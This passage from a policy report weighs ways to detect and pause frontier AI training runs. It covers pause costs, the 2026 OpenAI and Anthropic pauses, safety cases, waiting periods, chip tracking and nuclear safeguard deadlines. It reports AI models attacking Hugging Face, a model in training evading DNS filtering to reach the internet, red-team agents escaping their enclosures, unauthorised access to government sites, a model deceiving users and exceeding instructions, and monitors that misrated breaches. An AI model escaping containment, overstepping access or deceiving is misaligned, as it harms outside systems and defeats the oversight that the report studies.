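The legal authority to pause or stop a run is weak, because the strongest powers in existing laws apply to models at release or on the market. Amodei's proposed power to block training would fill part of the gap. It would also cover internal use, and authorities could exercise it under a clear procedure if tests or audits showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI's proposals are looser, and the international standards it wants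 would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

### What a pause costs

If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million to $7.2 million a day, and Example AI's 33 days of pretraining cost about $160 million to $240 million. Rental prices vary with contract length and can change quickly, so an inspector should use the current rate.

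Pausing early costs less by comparison. If the inspector pauses the run on day 5, after the records fail to explain the alarm, and the inspection clears the company on day 9, the mistaken pause costs $19 million to $29 million. If the alarm is correct, the pause stops the run at 15% of its planned compute, or 2.7 doublings short. Without a provisional pause, the full 15-day procedure would stop it only 1.1 doublings short.

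A pause costs more at a faster site. At the same price for each H100-equivalent, the whole Abilene site costs $49 million to $73 million a day, so a four-day pause there would cost more than the 3.2-day run it interrupted. A regulator would find it hard to pause such a run on a weak signal, which is another reason to settle questions before the run starts.

If the inspector paused every flagged run among the earlier 1,000 for four days, and each was the size of Example AI's, the 49 false alarms would waste $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion, or $52 million to $78 million for each breach caught. Waiting for an independent second alarm would cut the waste per breach caught to about $3 million to $4 million, but the inspector would miss 1.8 more breaches on average. Pausing on the first alarm would catch those too, at roughly $500 million to $750 million each. That could be worth paying if a breach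 risked damage well above the $1 billion in Anthropic's October draft bill, but not if a form was filed late. The calculation assumes there is time for a second check.

Rental prices are only a rough guide to what the developer loses. The developer can reduce the loss by using paused chips to serve customers or run experiments. But a delayed model can delay revenue and leave a company behind its competitors, as Anthropic warned investors in its October share-offering filing, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Lotz reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost $200 million to $300 million, but falling behind competitors might matter more.

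### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused or delayed several pieces of frontier training in 2026, all by their own decision. The table gives the four main cases.

| Developer and period | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous cyber ability in a coming model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
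| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves well and the safeguards work |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Gap closed and further attack tests done |
| Anthropic, November–January | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement that security and alignment are good enough |

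OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains why the company paused some of its training. OpenAI had already suspended tool use that could reach the internet from its research clusters because its models had attacked Hugging Face. It then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and held back the largest run while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

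In August OpenAI also adopted an unusually strict rule for its internal alarms. If its monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff on call. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof in the five responses above. The rule suits a company that knows its own systems and can restart a job the same day, but an outside regulator would struggle to apply it to a whole pretraining run.

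On 20 September, a model in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups (the requests that turn web addresses into numbers) and queried a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a reviewer began work three minutes after that. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. If the alert had the highest priority, they missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

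OpenAI has since built a control that stops further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. This will help if the September delay came from carrying out the order, but it will save very little time if the delay came from staff deciding whether to give it.

OpenAI stopped the affected run first and then extended the pause to its most capable models. Before restarting, it set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape their enclosures and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, without the model that had caused the incident.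 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

The Associated Press gave a different account of the trigger. It reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer (carried by the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*). OpenAI's incident report is better evidence because it gives the September breach as the reason and describes the run that OpenAI stopped, though the timing of the disclosure is suggestive. The pause was separate from OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That model deceived users and exceeded its instructions in tests, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,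 and OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base.

Outsiders helped uncover some of the incidents, but OpenAI does not credit any outside monitor with prompting a pause. Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. An OpenAI agent also gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. A regulator relying on the company's report would have learned of the incident 12 weeks after it happened.

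### One Anthropic delay or two?

Anthropic said in its share-offering filing of 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first secure the weights and improve alignment.

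The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* treats these as the same delay, which is probably right. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model, the security reason is the same, and "more than a month" is consistent with six weeks. A company can also announce in October that it has delayed a run planned for November. Hindustan Times describes a pause in training that would later continue, which would suggest a run already under way, but the same article also says Anthropic delayed the pretraining. Neither of Anthropic's statements identifies the model, so there may have been a second, earlier delay.

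Anthropic says that no security incident, or credible fear of one, caused the delay. According to Mynavi News, the company will postpone the run again if its security and alignment work isn't ready in January, and is continuing smaller research projects in the meantime. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

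Anthropic has also paused work because of incidents. Four of its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connection on. The company suspended some of those tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, according to Hindustan Times. The coverage of the filing does not credit any outside monitor with the decision to pause.

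Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the January start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post's author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The criticism is fair about the public record, but a declaration filed before the delay would have recorded the original date, and an electricity meter at the named site could show roughly when pretraining began. Embedded evaluators with access to computing records could also confirm the start, if their contract allowed them to publish it.

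### Safety cases before training

The companies chose most of their restart conditions only after something had gone wrong. They could use a safety case to set such conditions in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses safety cases to support decisions to deploy a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes training and fine-tuning.

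According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully, and that older safety frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for these cases, built on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

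The table outlines how Example AI could apply the idea to its ten days of reinforcement learning. The evidence in it follows OpenAI's guidelines fairly closely, but the conditions for a halt are invented.

| Claim | Evidence before the run | Finding that halts the run |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | People and AI agents check the tasks and scoring scripts | More than 1% of sampled high scores came from cheating |
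| The model cannot reach the internet | Earlier checkpoints try to break out of the test environment | Any successful outside connection |
| Staff would notice a breakout and stop it | Planted incidents and a timed stopping drill | A missed incident, or a stop that takes over 30 minutes |

Agreeing on these findings beforehand reduces argument about whether an alarm is serious enough to act on. If the model connects to the internet, for example, the company has broken a condition it wrote itself, and the inspector does not have to prove that the connection did harm.

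The September incident also exposed the weakness of such cases. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and had also assumed that its monitor would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitor did catch the incident on 20 September, but OpenAI then found others that it had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the agent's requests had reached outside services without obtaining the information it was seeking, and the monitoring process took this failure as a sign that the agent had never reached the internet. Assuming that a barrier works can therefore make monitoring less likely to detect that it has failed. OpenAI responded by blocking this route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough.

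A developer's safety case is also only as rigorous as its reviewers require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but no outsider can veto them. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in an essay of 30 November that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds, but did not say how this would be enforced or what governments would do.

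OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. thezvi isn't sure that safety cases would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice. The voluntary White House accord may add some scrutiny, as its six signatories aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). A regulator could go further by requiring the safety case with the declaration, 30 days before the run, and treating the failure of any stated assumption as grounds for an immediate pause.

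### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives inspectors time regardless of how fast the chips are. Anthropic is trying one itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. He presents both waits as limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors that would give human researchers time to study each new model.

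A 14-day wait is too short for the procedure described earlier, which takes ten days to test a checkpoint and another six to decide and halt the run. A 60-day wait would easily be long enough for one round, but not for an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic, which took 85 days. A 90-day wait would just cover an assessment of that length.

The wait does not get shorter as sites grow. If a developer used each new model to help design the next, each generation would take at least 93 to 123 days with a 60- to 90-day wait and a 33-day run, which allows three or four generations a year. On the whole Abilene site, where the run takes 3.2 days, the limit would be about four to six a year. Without the wait, research time would be almost the only limit. A developer could still train new models with help from older AI systems during the wait, so the rule slows one route to faster progress without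 stopping training.

Waiting after training has finished also costs less than pausing for the same length of time during training, because the chips can do other permitted work. The main drawback is slower research. Fourteen idle days in the middle of Example AI's pretraining would cost $67 million to $101 million.

A waiting period that begins at the end of training cannot stop the model from being built or protect outsiders during the run. Models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the September breach happened during training. Risks like these call for safety cases, monitoring and the power to pause.

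A legal waiting period would also need a precise start. Otherwise, a developer could do capability research with a checkpoint saved a week before training ended and still comply with the letter of the rule. It could also declare a model finished, start the wait, and then do another round of reinforcement learning. The law should cover checkpoints as well as the final weights, and restart the waiting period whenever further training raises the model's test scores by more than an agreed amount.

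The exemption for safety work is harder to police because the developer decides which research counts as safety. Better tools for monitoring models, for example, are useful for safety but may also help engineers train a stronger successor. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which its author has found an agent can ignore. An inspector could require the developer to log every research job that uses the new model during the wait, along with its purpose, and have embedded evaluators check a random sample.

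## How warning during training compares with earlier and later warning

Waiting periods give inspectors time after training has ended. Inspectors can also look for warnings long before training begins, when a developer buys chips and builds a site. Construction gives early warning but little information about the model, and inspectors learn the most from testing the finished model, which happens last. The table compares the stages, with any numbers based on Example AI's site and 33-day run.

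| | Construction and chip purchases | The training run | The finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical warning time | One to two years for the largest sites | 24 days for the 33-day run; none for a 3.2-day run unless the developer declares it beforehand | Up to 30 days under the US review; none if the developer uses the model internally at once |
| What the signal establishes | How much computing the site could do | That a large run is under way, and since when | What the model can do, as far as testers can bring it out |
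| Cost of a false alarm | $290–430 million if 100,000 H100s start work 60 days late | $19–29 million for a four-day pause | About $80 million for each $1 billion of yearly sales that a 30-day delay holds back |
| What an inspector can still prevent | All training at the site | The rest of the run, and the spread of the weights | Release, but not copying that has already happened |

### What construction data are good for

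A warning during construction causes much disruption only if the regulator stops the work. The regulator can ask the owner who will use the site while building continues, and there is usually at least a year to get an answer. Stopping the work on suspicion would nearly always be a mistake, because any site large enough for a forbidden run could also serve a great many customers. An inspector can work out from the size of Example AI's site that it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly a month, but not whether anyone intends to do so.

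IFP fears that a public backlash against AI could lead to "poorly-reasoned policy measures", such as broad bans on new data centres. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also take away computing that people could use for other problems. This is a sound objection to a ban, but a much weaker one to a duty to register a large site before connecting it to the grid.

Chips are easier to track than buildings because few companies make them. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department track sales of American chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to track chips after they are sold. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately wherever a government lets them in. A chip can also report its location by answering messages from servers in known places. If the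 answer arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so the method requires better protection than most chips have now.

### The case for acting during the run

A training run is the first evidence of what the owner is doing with the chips. Example AI might use its finished site to serve customers for months before training anything large on it. Once pretraining starts, a fast meter could detect its rhythm in the site's electricity use within minutes, and the inspector can compare the start date with the declaration. A false alarm also causes the least disruption at this stage, at least on a site of this size, because the inspector can settle it in days.

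The weights are also easiest to control during the run, when they are normally on the training cluster and in its storage. After that, the developer may copy them to the many sites that serve customers, share them with partners or publish them. An inspector who seals the weights during training therefore has far fewer copies to find than one who arrives after release. Copies can also spread quickly, since an 810-gigabyte checkpoint crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 minutes.

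### The case against it

The most obvious weakness of warning during training is that it leaves little time to act, since the largest sites can finish a run before the inspector has confirmed the alarm. Advance notice solves this for developers who file honestly, but not for the dishonest ones, whom an inspector most wants to catch.

Stopping a run also leaves behind a partly trained model. By the time the 15-day procedure halts Example AI's run, the model has been trained with about twice as much compute as GPT-4, so the halt achieves little unless the inspector seals the weights too.

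Training methods that use less compute let developers stay below the size at which training runs are monitored. Example AI's cluster could train gpt-oss-120B in 40 hours, with half the compute that triggers a notice in the EU. Scher and colleagues count that model among the near-frontier models of 2025. Developers also do more of the work after pretraining. The estimate that they could increase the compute for this work tenfold every four months does not measure how much more capable the models become.

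Both trends weaken construction data even more than run data, because a smaller run needs a smaller site. They hardly affect tests of the finished model, which measure its ability however the developer achieved it. This is the best argument for keeping a late check, though the check works only if someone submits the model for testing.

### The American pre-release review

The United States chose a late check in 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability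 to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review, but the final version allows 30, the law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump was due to sign the earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days would be long enough for the test and halt assumed earlier, but not for an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic.

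The public gets somewhat more warning than the 30-day period alone would give, because the period ends when partners receive the model, normally before general release. Developers may also ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If a company asked about a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, the review would give warning during training, but the order does not require anyone to ask.

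Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. When the framework was due in August, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

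The one well-documented episode happened before the framework was ready. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq (2026). Days after the company released the public version, Fable 5, reports appeared that users could get around its safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more powerful version, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

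The preview had therefore not settled whether the safeguards worked. That is weak evidence against a 30-day review, since nobody has published what officials tested or how long they had. The episode is stronger evidence of how disruptive a shutdown can be. This one lasted 18 days and affected customers worldwide, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over it. The shutdown was also possible only because Anthropic could switch off access itself. If the company had published the weights, an order to withdraw them would have achieved very little.

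Several bills would make late checks compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA their models and information about training before release. The NSA would have 30 days, plus a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would prevent an inactive regulator from holding up companies, but if the NSA had too few staff to finish its reviews in time, developers could release models that it had not fully checked.

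Anthropic's October draft bill is narrower. Independent evaluators who found an imminent severe risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other agency could suspend development, deployment or internal use. The 72-hour limit would apply only to reporting, so the assessment and the court case would still add time.

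Staffing may matter as much as legal power. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent head since. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million.

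A pre-release review also misses any model that its developer never releases. Two federal bills address this, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can substantially speed up AI research. Neither duty would help an inspector stop a run, but both would reveal models that a release review misses.

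### A cooperative developer and a rival state

Suppose Example AI obeys a national law that requires a declaration 30 days before training. Its regulator learns of the run on day −30, can watch it from day 0 and gets the first test results on day 18. Reinforcement learning ends on day 50, and a 30-day review would then run until day 80. A regulator with only that review would first see the model on day 50, after the developer had used all the compute. It would have 80 days less warning than it would get from the declaration, and no chance to object to the plan.

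Because the developer reports its own sites, construction data add little here beyond a check that the list is complete. Monitoring the run is the best single choice in this setting, because the notice lengthens the warning time and the developer's records reduce false alarms. It also lets the regulator raise objections before the product is finished and customers are waiting for it.

A rival state would not announce its training runs or share meter readings or checkpoints. Without an agreement, foreign governments would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and whatever their intelligence agencies could find. IFP wants American agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing without their consent. These sources can show that a large site exists, but rarely which runs take place there, and a military model may never be released for anyone to test. Dependable warning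 is therefore available only before training starts. Governments can still refuse to sell chips at that stage, but during a run they can do little except protest.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at the sites it covered and allow short-notice inspections, so they could monitor a run much as a national regulator could. It would still rely on chip tracking and informants to find hidden sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that gave up its lead under an agreement would therefore want to learn of cheating well within that time. It would have a better chance of doing so by detecting an undeclared site that takes a year to build than by detecting a run that takes a month.

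### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to decide how quickly it must detect a breach. Its safeguards aim for "timely detection" of a state diverting enough nuclear material for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that in 1977 the agency's advisers proposed numbers for the amount, the detection time, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm.

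The detection time depends on how fast a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Cochran quotes the resulting goals, which are to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated material that can go straight into a weapon, three months for such material in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or conversion. The agency can allow longer in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

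An AI inspector could set deadlines as the IAEA does, by how long each site would need to reach the limit. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s take 331 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 37,000 take about three months, and 100,000 take 33 days. These times happen to be close to the IAEA's three timeliness goals. Inspectors could visit the smallest of these sites once a year and the largest every month, while Abilene, which needs 3.2 days, would require a permanent meter and notice before each run.

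The IAEA cautiously assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for the weapon. An AI inspector should likewise assume that the developer has its data and post-training recipe ready and can devote the whole site to one run.

Cochran's main criticism of the one-month goal, that it leaves too little time to respond, also applies to AI. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state needs to make weapon parts from metal, and even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He thinks the agency's staff could not finish their report to its governing board in time. If inspectors visited an AI site only as often as it could finish a training run, they might arrive on the last day, too late to respond. For 100,000 H100s, visits would have to be no more than 20 days apart to leave the 13 days needed for confirming, deciding and halting.

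Nuclear accounting also leaves an unexplained remainder. In Cochran's example, a small plant extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. Its accounts normally fail to balance by 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium, or 4 to 8 kilograms, which is up to one bomb's worth. Example AI's electricity bill also leaves an unexplained remainder, on a larger scale.

The comparison with plutonium fails because checkpoints can be copied. A thief can copy a checkpoint and leave the original untouched, whereas stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves that amount missing. Inspectors therefore cannot detect stolen weights by taking stock, and returning the stolen copy does not undo the theft.

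Deadlines for AI would also go out of date faster than those for nuclear material. The conversion times in the 2022 glossary are the same ones Cochran quoted in 2005, because they depend on chemistry and metalworking, and the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't change at a rate comparable to AI. AI sites and algorithms improve so fast that a regulator would have to revise both its deadlines and its limit at least once a year.

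An AI inspector has an easier job than a nuclear inspector in one respect, because a single site on Example AI's scale is hard to conceal. A centrifuge plant that could make 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might use less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres, according to an analysis by Marvin Miller that Cochran quotes. A state could hide such a plant in an ordinary industrial building. Example AI's run draws 1,400 times as much power as the plant.

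Experience with the nuclear deadlines is discouraging. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because there is no record of the states that inspections deterred. His stronger argument is that the agency lacks the resources to meet its goals at every facility, and the calculations include hundreds that pose very little risk.

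### Combining the stages

A layered scheme uses construction and chip data to rank sites by how quickly each could reach the limit, so that monitoring can focus on the riskiest ones. Data from the training run then show which of the watched sites need an inspection, and tests of the finished model show whether the earlier judgement was right.

Suppose a regulator learns from a building permit that a company plans a site with 120,000 H100s. The site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 28 days, so it goes near the top of the list, and the regulator requires a sealed meter before the site opens. This is much easier than arguing for a meter once the site is running. The IAEA similarly requires states to send preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Eight months after the site opens, the meter records a pattern of electricity use that looks like training but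 does not match any declared run. The regulator then works through the responses described earlier, from a question to the company up to a pause.

The regulator can then check the whole process against the finished model. If the developer declared 10²⁵ FLOP but the model performs far better than forecasts for a run of that size, the regulator has reason to reopen the records. The developer may simply have found a better training method, which the regulator would also want to know. If a model from a site the regulator ranked as low-risk turns out to have dangerous abilities, the ranking needs to change.

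Each stage depends on the one before it, so a site missing from the list never gets a meter. If its owner also keeps the model private, the model never gets a final test. This gap is serious because Epoch has matched only 15% of frontier AI chips to an identified facility. Inspectors could reduce it by visiting some low-ranked sites at random and by running a whistleblower programme that covers every stage.

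The scheme has no single author, but several proposals contain most of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating the chips first, excluding sites too small to matter, and then checking that the rest are not carrying out large runs. It treats testing models as a separate goal. It also puts more weight on tracking chips than buildings, which would help detect runs spread over many small sites that a ranking by size would miss.

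Baker and colleagues also argue for layers of verification, but their six operate in parallel, and each would ideally be enough on its own to verify compliance. The two designs combine well, since an inspector could follow the sequence for most sites and use two or three kinds of evidence at the few where missing a violation would be most dangerous.

Much of the doubt about these systems comes from the people who propose them. Baker and colleagues have doubts about the technical layers, and they also warn that verification could itself concentrate information and power. One of their safeguards requires several parties to approve any enforcement action. *Mechanisms* says that most of its methods need years of development and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, though inspectors with physical access could often do without the missing technology.

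Fist and colleagues' more basic reservation is that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing AI research would outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They also oppose creating any apparatus that is likely to be misused. They still support building verification tools, because these would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small. Under IFP's plan, a consortium of government and industry would test the tools on real hardware and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre, where inspectors could measure how often each layer fails.
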